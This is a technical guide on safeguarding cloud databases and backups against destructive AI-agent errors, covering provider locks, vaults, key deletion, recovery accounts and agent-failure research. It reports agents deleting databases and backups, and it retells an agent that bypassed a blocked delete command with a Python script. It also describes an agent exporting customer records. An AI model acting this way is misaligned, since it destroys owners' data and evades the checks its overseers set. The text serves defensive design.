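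AWS can delete a database in a failed state only if the caller skips the final snapshot. The final snapshot therefore doesn't protect against an agent that tries to fix a failed database by deleting and recreating it.

AWS advises customers who delete a database by mistake to contact its support team immediately, because recovery might be possible for up to six days, though AWS does not guarantee it.

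Final and manual snapshots remain after the database is deleted, but they aren't immutable. An agent with the right permission can delete them with another call. It can also delete automated backups that an earlier caller chose to keep, using a command described in AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups*. An agent cleaning up an old project might do this because AWS charges for these copies until someone deletes them.

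### How S3 locks a file

AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains how the feature works on S3. It requires versioning, because S3 locks a particular version of a file and not the file's name. Suppose an online shop stores its backups in a bucket that locks every new version for 30 days:

1. At 02:00 on 1 March, the shop uploads a file called "shop-backup". S3 stores it as version 1, adds 30 days to its creation time, and records a retention date of 31 March.
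2. On 10 March, an agent asks S3 to delete "shop-backup" without specifying a version. S3 replies "200 OK", the standard code for success, and adds a delete marker as the newest version.
3. The agent asks S3 to delete version 1. S3 refuses with "403 Forbidden".
4. The agent uploads an empty file with the same name. S3 accepts it as a new version and leaves version 1 unchanged.
5. On 31 March the lock on version 1 expires. S3 still has the version, but anyone with permission can now delete it.

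If an agent deletes a locked backup without specifying a version, the call succeeds and the agent could report that it had deleted the backup, although the data is intact. During an outage, a team should therefore list the versions in the bucket before concluding that a backup is gone. A successful delete call also doesn't show that the lock has failed, so anyone testing the lock has to specify a version in the call.

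A legal hold also locks a version, but it has no end date. If a version has both a legal hold and a retention date, S3 keeps it locked until the date has passed and someone has removed the hold. Anyone with permission to place legal holds can also remove them, so a hold doesn't protect against an agent with that permission.

### Locks that administrators can override

S3 has two lock modes. In governance mode, a user can delete a locked version or shorten its retention period, but only with a special permission and an explicit bypass header in the request. In compliance mode, no user, not even the root user, can do either. A user with permission can extend the period, but the only way to delete the version early is to delete the AWS account.

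AWS's web console includes the bypass header by default, so an administrator with the special permission can delete a version in governance mode without an extra step. A program has to add the header to its request, but this offers little protection because an agent can find the header in AWS's documentation. As with deletion protection, a company that relies on governance mode has to withhold the permission from the agent.

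AWS also offers variable retention, for customers who don't know the end date when they store the file. An "event hold" keeps the version locked, and the chosen retention period starts when someone releases the hold. With a 30-day period in compliance mode, an agent that released the hold by mistake still couldn't delete the version for 30 days. AWS suggests using this delay to recover from ransomware or accidental deletion.

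Azure's object storage similarly offers unlocked and locked policies. Both block deletions and overwrites, but someone can shorten or delete an unlocked policy. Microsoft recommends locking the policy, typically within 24 hours, which leaves little time to notice a mistake in the retention period. Google Cloud also has an unlocked mode, in which authorised users can change or remove a file's retention settings.

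### Locked backup vaults

A backup vault is a container for backups of disks, databases, servers and other resources. Locking a vault protects every backup in it. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud all give customers some time to change their minds before the lock becomes permanent.

| Vault | Trial period | After the lock becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Backup, compliance mode | At least 72 hours; the customer chooses the length | Nobody can change or remove the lock while the vault contains backups |
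| Azure Backup | No deadline; it lasts until someone locks the setting | Nobody can turn immutability off |
| Google Cloud backup vault | Until a date the customer chooses | Nobody can reduce the minimum retention period |

On AWS, delete calls already fail during the trial, which AWS calls "grace time", but an agent with permission could remove the lock and then delete the backups. The vault's status can be misleading because it shows "Locked: true" from the start, while the separate "LockDate" field shows when the trial ends. Vaults also have a governance mode, in which users with permission can remove the lock at any time.

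Azure's immutable vault setting has three states: disabled, enabled, and enabled and locked. Locking is irreversible, according to Microsoft's *Manage Azure Backup Immutable vault operations*. By default, backups stay immutable for as long as the backup policy keeps them. A company can choose a shorter period, for example by keeping backups for 180 days but making them immutable for only the first 30. This gives the company more control over storage costs, but someone could delete the backups early once the 30 days have passed.

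Every Google Cloud vault has a minimum retention period of 1 day to 99 years, and nobody, including Google Cloud, can delete a backup before it ends. The lock only stops anyone from reducing that minimum later. According to Google Cloud, a change to the minimum applies only to new backups, so an agent that reduced it on an unlocked vault still couldn't delete existing backups early. On Azure, an agent with enough permissions could turn off immutability on an unlocked vault and then delete its backups, although soft delete should still keep them for at least 14 days.

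An immutable backup can also prevent deletion of the server it came from. Since 17 February 2026, Microsoft has blocked deletion of an Azure SQL server, the resource that holds a customer's databases, while immutable long-term backups of those databases exist. An agent could still delete all the data in the databases.

### Old copies and corrupt copies

Immutability preserves a copy as it was, even if it is out of date or contains errors.

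Suppose the shop backs up its database every day at 02:00, and an agent deletes the database at 23:00. The newest locked copy is 21 hours old, so the shop loses 21 hours of orders. A stronger lock would make no difference, and only more frequent copies would reduce the loss.

The most recent backups may be impossible to lock. Azure SQL's short-term backups let a customer restore a database to a chosen moment, but according to Microsoft Tech Community, they can't be immutable because Azure frequently overwrites them. If an agent destroys these backups, the customer has to restore from an older long-term backup and loses more data.

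Now suppose an agent doesn't delete anything but introduces a fault that gradually overwrites customers' addresses with wrong ones. The website stays online, and nobody notices for ten days. The shop makes a copy every day at 02:00 and keeps each one for seven days:

```
Day 0     02:00   the shop makes a clean copy
          15:00   the agent introduces the fault
Day 1     02:00   the shop makes the first corrupt copy
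Day 7     02:00   the clean copy from day 0 expires
Day 10    10:00   someone notices the wrong addresses
                  copies from days 4 to 10 remain, all corrupt
```

All seven copies are immutable, but none has all the correct addresses. The shop had about six and a half days to notice the fault before the last clean copy expired. If it had kept daily copies for 14 days, it could have restored the addresses from day 0, but it would still have had to merge them with ten days of legitimate changes.

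Keeping every daily copy for months is expensive, so a company might keep daily copies for two weeks and one copy from each month for a year. If nobody notices corruption for six weeks, the company still has a clean monthly copy, but it may be more than two months old.

### Deleted encryption keys

Deleting the encryption key can make a locked backup useless, because the copy remains in storage but nobody can read it. Customers can manage their keys themselves or let the provider do it. An agent can cause this problem only if its credential allows it to delete the key.

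Providers delay the deletion of keys to give customers time to cancel it:

| Provider | Waiting period | Default |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 7 to 30 days | 30 days |
| Google Cloud | At least 24 hours for most keys | 30 days |
| Azure | 7 to 90 days, but someone may be able to purge the key early | 90 days |

Google Cloud's *Key version states* notes that customers can set the waiting period for deletion only when they create the key, so an agent can't shorten it for an existing key. On AWS, whoever schedules a key's deletion chooses the waiting period, so an agent could choose seven days.

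AWS makes the key unusable as soon as someone schedules its deletion, but the mistake may not cause an immediate failure. Many services use the main key only to unlock a second key, which then encrypts the data. A system that has already unlocked the second key can keep running until it needs the main key again. The live database might therefore seem to work normally for much of the waiting period.

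A restore needs the main key, so it would probably fail sooner. A nightly restore test like Grigorev's could therefore reveal the mistake in time to cancel the deletion. AWS also lets customers set an alarm for attempts to use a key that is awaiting deletion.

AWS encrypts snapshots of a hosted database with the same key as the database, so deleting that key can affect both. A backup copied to another region uses the key of the vault that receives it, so losing the original key should not affect that copy. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a more isolated type of vault, which comes with a compliance lock and by default uses a key that AWS owns. Customers can't delete such keys, so an agent using a customer's credential can't either.

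For its object storage, Google Cloud won't destroy a key that encrypts locked files until the files' retention dates have passed. AWS's key service keeps no record of which data each key has encrypted, so it presumably can't make the same check. However, Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* warns that destroying a key can sometimes cause the provider to delete the encrypted resources permanently.

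Both providers recommend disabling a key before deleting it, because a disabled key can be turned back on. If a process runs quarterly, Google advises keeping the key disabled until that process has completed successfully. A company could let its agents disable keys but reserve deletion for a person.

### Missing backups and missing locks

A lock protects existing copies but doesn't ensure that the system keeps making new ones. Even on a locked Azure vault, someone can change the backup schedule or stop backing up a resource, as long as the old backups remain. An agent asked to reduce costs might change daily backups to monthly ones. Nothing would fail at first, but the newest copy could be almost a month old when the company needed it.

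A lock can cause backups to stop. On AWS, a company can set minimum and maximum retention periods for a locked vault. If an agent changes the backup plan to keep copies for 5 days and the vault's minimum is 7, new backup jobs fail. AWS also warns that if the role running a backup can't use the encryption key, the job may report success without backing up the data. A company should therefore monitor the age of its newest backup and regularly try to restore it.

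Some backups are never locked. According to AWS's *Configuring S3 Object Lock*, a customer has to turn on both versioning and Object Lock before locking any files. Even then, S3 locks a new version only if the bucket has a default retention period or the upload specifies one. The upload's setting overrides the bucket's default, so if a backup script sets one day of retention, the backup is locked for only one day, even in a bucket with a 30-day default. A rule on the bucket can enforce a minimum retention period.

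Vault locks can also leave gaps. Backups that were in an AWS vault before someone locked it keep their original expiry dates, even if those dates are earlier than the new minimum retention period would allow. Azure's vault immutability doesn't cover "operational" backups of files, disks and object storage.

A locked copy may also be temporarily unusable. On AWS, disabling a machine image prevents a server from being restored, even if its backup is in a locked vault. The copy still exists, and the owner can use it again after re-enabling the image.

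If a customer closes an AWS account, AWS eventually deletes even backups under a compliance lock. It suspends the account for 90 days and keeps the backups, then deletes the vault's contents unless the customer has reopened the account.

### The cost of a lock that nobody can remove

AWS doesn't charge extra for locking a vault, but the customer has to pay for storage until each backup expires. If someone sets a backup's retention to "Always" and the vault's grace time ends, AWS keeps that backup forever.

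A permanent lock can also conflict with a duty to erase personal data. EU law, for example, gives people the right to have a company erase their data in many circumstances. The company can remove a customer from its live database, but not from a locked backup before the retention date. If it restores that backup, it has to erase the customer's data again.

A company could encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and destroy that key when the customer asks for erasure. The locked copy would remain, but nobody could read those records. Google refuses to destroy keys for locked files, so the company would have to encrypt the records before uploading them instead of relying on Google's storage encryption. It would also have many more keys to protect from accidental deletion. A shorter retention period is simpler, but it leaves less time to notice corruption.

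An agent could also set a long lock by mistake. S3 accepts a bucket's default retention period in days or years, and AWS sets no maximum. Suppose an agent is supposed to lock a 10-terabyte backup for 30 days in compliance mode but enters 30 years. At an illustrative price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, the cost is:

- **30 days:** 10,000 GB × $0.023 = about $230
- **30 years:** $230 × 360 months = $82,800

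If the shop uploaded a full copy every day and nobody noticed the mistake for a week, storing the seven locked copies for 30 years would cost $579,600. Cheaper storage or smaller backups would reduce the bill, but the shop couldn't avoid it by deleting the files.

AWS vaults allow a similar mistake. AWS's two sample commands for locking a vault differ only in the option "changeable-for-days", which makes the lock permanent after the stated number of days. If the option is left out, the vault is in governance mode, and a user with permission can remove the lock. If an agent included the option by mistake at 18:00 on a Friday, with the minimum grace time of three days, the company would have until 18:00 on Monday to correct it.

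People make this kind of mistake too. In a February post, *Need to have help removing immutability lock*, marcj (2026) described making an Azure vault immutable before correcting its retention policy. A volunteer suggested waiting for the backups to expire or contacting Azure support. A Microsoft moderator replied that if the vault was locked, not even support could remove the lock, and recommended creating a new vault with the right settings. Six days after posting, marcj wrote that they had needed to contact support, but did not describe the outcome.

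Companies can limit the damage by capping the retention period. On S3, a rule on the bucket can set a maximum, such as 35 days. For backup vaults, AWS re:Post's *How to enforce Minimum and Maximum Retention Periods* describes using organisation-wide rules to limit the periods a lock can set. An agent that only uploads backups doesn't need permission to set retention periods, because S3 can apply the bucket's default.

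## What does a separate recovery account add?

A locked backup survives a delete call, but its owner can still lose it if the account that holds it is closed or becomes inaccessible. AWS eventually deletes even locked backups after an account is closed, and a company that can't log in to its account can't restore the backups stored there. A separate recovery account reduces this risk by holding another copy. Production systems can add backups to the recovery account but can't change or delete the ones already there.

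A credential with no rights in the recovery account can't be used to delete backups there, whichever method the agent tries. A command filter would have to cover every method. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview about the DataTalks.Club deletion, Grigorev retells a social media post about a coding agent that wrote a Python script to do the same thing as a delete command that a guardrail had blocked. The story is second-hand, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

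### From the live account to a clean one

Suppose an online shop sends its backups to a recovery account:

1. At 02:00 the backup service in the live account copies the database.
2. A role in the live account sends the copy to a vault in the recovery account. The role can add copies there but can't change or delete them.
3. A lock on the vault keeps the copy for 30 days.
4. At 15:00 an agent destroys the database and all the backups in the live account. If it also tries to delete the copy in the recovery account, the provider refuses.
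5. An engineer signs in with a recovery credential, which the shop keeps away from its live systems, and restores the copy into a new, empty account.
6. The team checks the data and connects the shop's website to the new database.

The shop restores into a new account because whatever caused the deletion may still be active in the old one. An agent running a mistaken cleanup could delete the restored database too.

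The role that sends the copies needs very few rights. AWS's sample policy for the receiving vault grants a group of accounts a single permission, "backup:CopyIntoBackupVault". *Offline backups in an online world*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives similar advice for defending against ransomware. It recommends that the devices sending backups should only be able to create new backups or add to existing ones, and that these devices should have no valid credentials while the storage is not in use.

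If the copies go to a plain S3 bucket, it also needs versioning, because permission to upload files includes permission to overwrite them.

An agent with write-only access can still stop the copies or send damaged ones. Other software can also stop them by accident. When AWS copies a machine image to some vaults, it briefly shares the image with one of its own accounts, and it warns that the copy fails if a security tool automatically revokes that access as unexpected sharing. The alarm for missing copies should therefore run in the recovery account, where a production agent can't turn it off.

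### What AWS offers

The simplest option is to copy backups to an ordinary vault in another AWS account. AWS requires both accounts to belong to the same organisation, which is a group of accounts under one management account. If someone deletes the original backup, the owner can transfer the copy back to the source account and restore it there. If the source account is gone, the owner would have to restore the copy in the recovery account.

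A logically air-gapped vault separates the backups further. AWS stores them in an account that it owns and always applies a compliance lock, with a minimum retention period of at least seven days. The customer can share the vault with chosen accounts, including accounts in another organisation. Those accounts can restore the backups directly, which is faster than copying them back first.

According to AWS, someone who gains root access to the backup account or the organisation's management account can make the backups inaccessible, even though they are still in the vault. NCSC's *Principles for ransomware resistant cloud backups* treats loss of access as a separate threat, pointing out that an attacker who can disable all of a customer's accounts doesn't need to delete the data.

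AWS's answer is multi-party approval, in which several people together can open another route to the vault. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes a process with these main steps:

1. The company creates a second organisation for recovery, with its own logins.
2. It appoints an approval team there and decides how many members must agree.
3. An administrator links the vault to the team.
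4. In an emergency, a recovery account requests access. The team members receive an email and approve or refuse the request in a separate portal.
5. If enough of them approve, the recovery account gets a "restore access" vault. This mirrors the backups but contains no data that anyone could change or delete.

The approval lets people restore backups but doesn't let them delete backups before the lock expires. An administrator of the original account can't disconnect the vault from the approval team without the team's consent, so an agent with that administrator's rights can't block this way of recovering backups by itself. But the company has to set this up in advance. AWS stores approval teams only in its Northern Virginia region, so an outage there could delay a recovery in another region.

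If someone closes the account that owns the vault, the recovery account can still use this route to restore or copy the backups until AWS's post-closure period ends, after which nobody can access them.

### What Azure and Google Cloud offer

Azure's Resource Guard is a separate resource that adds a second permission check to a backup vault. It does not hold a copy of the data. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes a backup administrator who runs the vault and a separate security administrator who owns the guard. When the backup administrator wants to do something the guard protects, the security administrator grants them a role and later removes it.

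The guard always covers turning off soft delete and removing the guard's own protection. Customers can exclude other operations, including deleting backups, shortening their retention and turning off immutability. A company that relies on the guard should therefore check which operations it has excluded. The guard doesn't cover restoring a backup, so the backup administrator can do that without approval. It also doesn't protect the live database.

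The company can put the guard in the same subscription as the vault, in another subscription, or in another tenant, which is a separate directory of users and logins. Microsoft says a separate tenant gives the most protection but takes the most work. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* warns that the arrangement fails if the backup administrator also has certain roles on the guard, because that person can then approve their own requests.

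Google Cloud lets customers create a backup vault in a different project from the servers it protects. *Introducing backup vaults for cyber resilience and simplified Compute Engine backups* (McFarland and Chajed, 2024) explains that Google keeps the data in a project it manages, and that customers can't see or directly access the underlying storage. If someone deletes the live project, the owner can restore the backups into a new one.

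According to Google Cloud, the vault has its own identity, which needs a role in the live project to back up virtual servers. An agent in the live project should therefore need no rights over the stored copies. To restore a server, an administrator gives the vault's identity a role in the destination project.

One vault setting can prevent a restore into a clean project. Whoever creates a vault chooses whether its backups can move only within the project, only within the organisation, or anywhere, and Google Cloud says this choice is permanent. The default is the organisation, which allows a restore into another of the company's projects but not into one outside the organisation. Allowing any destination would remove that limit but make the data easier to steal.

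| Arrangement | Who can delete a copy early? | Who can restore it? | What if the production account is lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS copy in another account | Administrators of that account, unless a compliance lock prevents it | The account holding the copy, or the source account after copying it back | The copy remains |
| AWS logically air-gapped vault | Nobody | The owner, accounts that share the vault, or a recovery account after approval | If that account owned the vault, approved restores work until the post-closure period ends |
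| Azure vault with Resource Guard | Someone with rights over both, unless the backup is immutable | The backup administrator | The guard can't help, because it holds no copy |
| Google Cloud vault in another project | Nobody, until the minimum retention period ends | An authorised user, into any project the vault allows | The copy remains, and the owner can restore it into a new project |

### When the separation fails

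A separate recovery account adds little protection if the agent can use it too. If the machine where the PocketOS agent found its token had also held an administrator's token for a recovery account, the agent could have deleted unlocked backups in that account as well. The NCSC recommends that ordinary users' devices be unable to modify cloud backups.

A single administrator role that spans both accounts has the same effect. Engineers often sign in once and switch between accounts, so an agent working in their session may be able to switch too. AWS notes that when backups and production share a login system, compromised credentials can block access to both.

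Storing credentials for both accounts with one hosting company can also expose both to a single attack. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Railway in October in which someone obtained and decrypted customers' stored variables, which commonly include passwords and access keys, from up to about 100,000 workspaces. If a customer had stored an administrator's key for its recovery account there, the attacker could have reached both the live data and the backups. With a write-only key, the attacker could have added backup copies but not deleted any.

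Infrastructure code can link accounts that otherwise look separate. Grigorev kept his development and production databases in one Terraform state, so one command destroyed both. If the same Terraform setup manages a recovery account, "terraform destroy" will try to delete the vaults there too. Locked backups should survive, but the command could still remove the sharing rules that people need to restore them. The recovery account therefore needs its own code, state file and credentials.

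Encryption keys can create another link. AWS recommends using its own key for an air-gapped vault. If company policy requires a customer-managed key, AWS advises keeping it in another account, in an organisation dedicated to recovery.

Grigorev has since put his new website in a separate Terraform project, but he kept the same AWS account because he works alone and wanted to avoid the overhead. He says he would use separate accounts for development and production if each service had its own team. A recovery account adds less overhead than that, because it may need only one storage bucket and one role that can write to the bucket, and nobody has to work in the account day to day.

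A company can test the separation by putting a disposable, unlocked copy in the recovery account. Working from the machine where the agent runs, an engineer collects every credential the agent could find and tries to delete the copy with each one. Every attempt should fail. The copy must be unlocked because a locked one would survive even if the agent had full control of the recovery account.

### UniSuper, 2024

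A recovery account with the same provider may not help if the provider itself makes the mistake. UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost a large part of its computing environment this way in 2024. Members could not log in from 29 April until 15 May, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024).

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when Google staff left one field blank in an internal tool while setting up a private cloud, a group of virtual servers reserved for UniSuper. The system therefore gave the private cloud a one-year term and deleted it when the term ended. Google normally warns customers before a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper had not requested this one, so no warning went out.

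The first public account made a second provider look essential. In a joint statement with Google on 8 May, UniSuper said the deletion had removed its systems in two geographies, and that backups with "an additional service provider" had minimised the data loss. The Pragmatic Engineer concluded that without those backups, UniSuper would have lost all its data held with Google.

The second provider probably helped UniSuper recover, but it may not have been the only source of usable data. In its later account, Google says the deletion affected one private cloud across two zones, and that UniSuper's backups in Google's own file storage, in the same region, survived. Google calls those backups and third-party backup software "instrumental" in the recovery. Google had a reputation to protect, but UniSuper's page now directs readers to this account as a clarification. Duplicating the servers in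 a second location did not protect them, but the backups survived because they were in a different service.

### Railway's suspension, May 2026

On 19 May 2026 Google suspended Railway's production account, which cut off access to the data but did not delete it. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) say in *Incident Report* that Google restored access to the account ten minutes after Railway identified the cause, but the servers were still off and the disks inaccessible. All the disks were ready about an hour and a half later, and the whole outage lasted about eight hours.

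Railway also ran customers' systems on AWS and on its own hardware, and these kept running. However, Railway's network got its routes to them from a system on Google Cloud, so nobody could reach them once the network's saved routes expired.

InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that customers could not retrieve their database backups because Railway's dashboard and API were also down. Deletion protection and locks would not have helped, but a recent copy elsewhere would have let a customer restart its service without waiting for Railway or Google. One customer told InfoQ that it had made an emergency move to Azure.

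The companies' explanations differ. Khanduri and De Arkland say Google suspended the account incorrectly, as part of an automated action that covered many accounts, and did not contact individual customers beforehand. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Google had detected a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts and had warned affected users. TechRadar does not name its source for this claim or show that Railway received a warning. Google quickly restored the account, which suggests that it did not consider a lasting suspension necessary.

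Google's suspension covered many accounts, so it might also have included a recovery account that Railway held with Google. A copy with another provider avoids this risk, but only if the owner can reach and restore it using logins, encryption keys and instructions that don't depend on the first provider.

### When a second provider is worth the cost

A copy for another provider usually has to be in a portable format, such as exported files, because an AWS database snapshot is made for restoring on AWS. Grigorev's nightly script exports his database to files in S3. The script can also turn those files back into a database on his own computer.

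Much of the cost can come from moving data out of the first provider. Suppose a shop has a 100-gigabyte database and keeps each copy for a month. At illustrative prices of 9 cents per gigabyte to transfer the data and 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month to store it, the shop would pay:

| Copies sent each month | Transfer per month | Storage per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $270 | $69 | $4,068 |
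| 4 | $36 | $9 | About $540 |

If losing access to the provider would cost the shop $50,000, and the second copy would prevent all of that loss, daily copies pay for themselves only if the chance of such a loss is above about 8% a year. Four copies a month pay for themselves if the chance is above about 1%. If the shop could never recover its data and would lose a $1 million business as a result, these thresholds fall to about 0.4% and 0.05%.

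Google called the UniSuper deletion the first of its kind on its cloud, so a yearly risk of 8% seems much too high for most customers. A sensible compromise for many companies would be to keep frequent copies in a recovery account with their main provider and less frequent copies with a second provider. Daily copies with the second provider make more sense for data that nobody could recreate, or for a service that cannot be offline for days. Staff time adds to the cost, because someone has to maintain the second set of backups and practise restoring them.

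### Testing a restore

A backup in another account is useful only if someone can restore it. Grigorev now tests his automated AWS backups every night, as *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes:

1. At 02:00 AWS makes its automated backup.
2. At about 03:00 a script creates a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes.
3. Another script counts the rows in the table of emails to check that the database responds.
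4. It stops the new database, so Grigorev pays for storage but not for computing.
5. It deletes the copy restored the previous night.

This shows that the backup exists, that AWS can read it, and that the restored database starts and answers a query. It also gives Grigorev a measured restore time and a recent database that he can start in an emergency. But such a simple check would miss several faults:

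| Fault | Would the test reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The backup is missing or unreadable | Yes |
| Someone has disabled the encryption key | Probably |
| Another table is empty | No |
| The rows are there but contain wrong values | No |
| The website can't connect to the restored database | No |
| Someone has closed the AWS account | No, because the test runs in the same account |

The query can succeed even if the table it counts has lost all its data. Suppose an agent empties every table at 23:00. The 02:00 backup contains the empty tables, and the query returns zero without an error. Unless the script checks that number, it deletes the previous night's good copy. The older automated backups would still exist, but the ready-made replacement would be empty.

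A better test would compare the row counts with the previous night's, check the date of the newest order, and keep the older copy if anything looks wrong. The team should also periodically restore a backup from the recovery account into an empty account, without production credentials, and run the whole application on it. AWS lists restore testing as one reason to share an air-gapped vault with another account. If a restore needs several people's approval, those people should take part in the rehearsal, because an approver who has left the company could delay a real recovery.

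The test itself adds a program that deletes a database every night. If that program used the wrong name, it could delete the live database, so its role should be able to delete only the restored copies.

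## Which agent errors do the safeguards contain, and which get through?

Together, the safeguards can contain most errors that delete data, if no single credential can override them all. They are less reliable against gradual corruption, and they do almost nothing about money spent, data disclosed or messages sent.

### Eight errors and four safeguards

The table assumes that the owner has set up each safeguard properly and that the agent's credential can't remove it.

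| Error | Deletion protection | Soft delete | Immutable backup | Recovery account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a resource | Yes: the provider refuses the call | Yes, if someone notices before the window closes | Yes, but the owner loses changes made since the last copy | Yes, even if the live account is lost, but with the same gap in recent data |
| Deleting its backups | Partly: it stops backups from disappearing with the database, but not a separate call to delete them | Sometimes: only some services have a recovery window for backups | Yes: the provider refuses until the lock expires | Yes: the agent has no rights over the copies there |
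| Dropping tables | No: this is a data call | Usually no: the server still exists, so there is nothing to undelete | Yes, back to the last copy | Yes, back to the last copy |
| Silent corruption | No: nobody is deleting a resource | Rarely: it may keep overwritten files, but not old database rows | Partly: a clean copy must outlast the time it takes to notice | Partly: later copies contain the corruption too |
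| Outage from delete-and-recreate | Yes: the provider refuses the first step | Partly: it shortens the outage, unless the new resource has taken the old name | Partly: it saves the data, but the service is down during the restore | Partly: it saves the data, but engineers must reconnect the service |
| Runaway spending | No: it blocks removal, not creation | No: the owner may pay for deleted data until the window closes | No: a long lock can add to the bill | No: it doesn't limit what the agent buys in the live account |
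| Disclosed data | No: copying data deletes nothing | No: the original never went missing | No: a restore can't recall other people's copies | No: it adds another copy to keep secret |
| Messages or payments already sent | No: sending is not a deletion | No: the window covers the sender's data, not the recipient's | No: it preserves the record of a payment, not the money | No: it can show what the agent sent, but can't recall it |

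Wang and colleagues found harm in 72 real incidents. Twenty of these were data disclosures or escapes from restricted environments, which no backup can reverse.

Dropped tables are one reason a company needs backups as well as deletion protection. Kaya and colleagues used scripts, not a language model, to run a set of destructive mistakes on four common database systems. Without any preparation, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and system permanently destroyed protected rows, but none did with the minimum backup described in each system's documentation.

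The researchers made each backup just after loading the data, and nobody added anything before the mistake, so the result shows that the documented procedures work but not how much recent data a business would lose. On two of the systems, MySQL and MariaDB, the restore also left in place an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created, so the owner should check the accounts as well as the data after an agent error.

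Some databases have an equivalent of soft delete for tables. Apache Cassandra takes a snapshot before anyone drops or empties a table. When small language models worked on Cassandra with its default settings, they destroyed protected rows in 62 of 432 trials, and the snapshots could undo every loss. ClickHouse can restore a dropped table for eight minutes by default, but it can't restore an emptied one.

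Corruption is harder to contain because the resource still exists and may appear to work. Deleting and recreating a live system can cause a long outage without losing any data, as apparently happened in the Kiro case. Only a safeguard that refuses the deletion can prevent such an outage, since the others help only after the service is down.

### Effects outside the account

A cloud provider can restore a disk because it controls the disk, but it doesn't control an email in someone else's inbox. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, similarly notes that payments and messages often can't be undone because the agent doesn't own them.

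*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which classifies public reports of agent failures, includes two examples of such effects. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In a more serious case, an agent at a financial services firm exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration.

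The undo features in agent products don't cover actions the agent has already completed in outside systems. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined 38 products that run agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and 12 research systems. None of the products could compensate for such an action, for example by automatically cancelling an order. Three of the research systems had tested something similar, but there was no public report of anyone using it in real work.

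Even local recovery has a poor public record. Hapuarachchi found 128 reports of people using a recovery feature, which could be an approval prompt or a log as well as undo. The run recovered fully in 19 cases and partly in 54, recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in the other 10. These counts are not failure rates, because most of the evidence comes from bug reports, which people file when something breaks. In one case, a user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes.

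The useful safeguards against outside effects act before those effects happen. *Cordon* (2026) proposes grouping an agent's actions so that a system can accept or reject them together. It separates local changes, which the system can roll back, from messages and network requests, which the system has to delay, audit or compensate for. A company could, for instance, hold an agent's payments overnight so that staff have time to cancel them before the money leaves. Preventing runaway spending similarly requires a limit on what the agent can create.

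Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for preventing data disclosures. Once an agent has read data, a person must approve any later call that could send data outside, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recordings of earlier agent sessions, this rule would have stopped all 29 attack actions that they could identify, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that required approval only before the agent wrote something. In normal sessions, it added nine approval prompts to the 1,895 that the simpler rule produced.

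All 11 extra catches depended on treating a web page visit as a possible leak, because a web address can carry data. The recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody tested how an agent or user would respond to the prompts.

### When is an action reversible?

Waghmare and Sufi's main proposal is to sort agent actions by how completely someone can reverse them. They suggest a rule for each of five classes:

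| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The caller can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then tell a person |
| R2, compensable | A further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
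| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

An action the program doesn't recognise counts as R4 unless trustworthy information about the tool supports a lower class. Exact restoration, which R1 promises, has three requirements:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, in an accessible version history or a copy made beforehand.
2. The caller can already write that state back without another person's help.
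3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A copy that only the provider can restore fails the second requirement. Railway had PocketOS's data in its own backup, but neither the agent nor Crane could restore it, so the deletion was at best "hard to recover". The backup also failed the third requirement, because the missing records had disrupted car rentals before the data came back.

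A well-separated backup fails the second requirement too. The agent has no credential for the recovery account, which protects the data but also means the agent can't restore anything without a person. So the agent should ask before deleting the original, however good the backup is.

Even with a full copy, a restore can erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi's file tests compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit after a person had also changed the file:

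| Method | Person's change in another paragraph | Person's change on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole earlier file | Erased the person's work in 4 of 4 tests | Erased the person's work in 4 of 4 tests |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Left the file alone in 4 of 4 | Left the file alone in 4 of 4 |
| Merge the changes | Removed the agent's edit and kept the person's in 4 of 4 | Left the conflict for a person in 4 of 4 |

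In one Git project, an agent committed a change and a contributor then committed another. Undoing the latest commit with the standard command removed the contributor's change from the history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file was still on the disk. A more selective method worked in a small database. It reversed only the row that the agent had altered, and only if nobody had changed that row since, so later edits to other rows survived.

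Restoring a cloud database can also erase valid data. If an agent damages one table in a shop's database at noon and the shop notices at 6 p.m., rolling the whole database back to noon would erase six hours of valid orders. The shop could instead restore a snapshot from before the damage as a second database and copy back only the damaged table, but it would still have to reconcile any legitimate changes made to that table since the snapshot.

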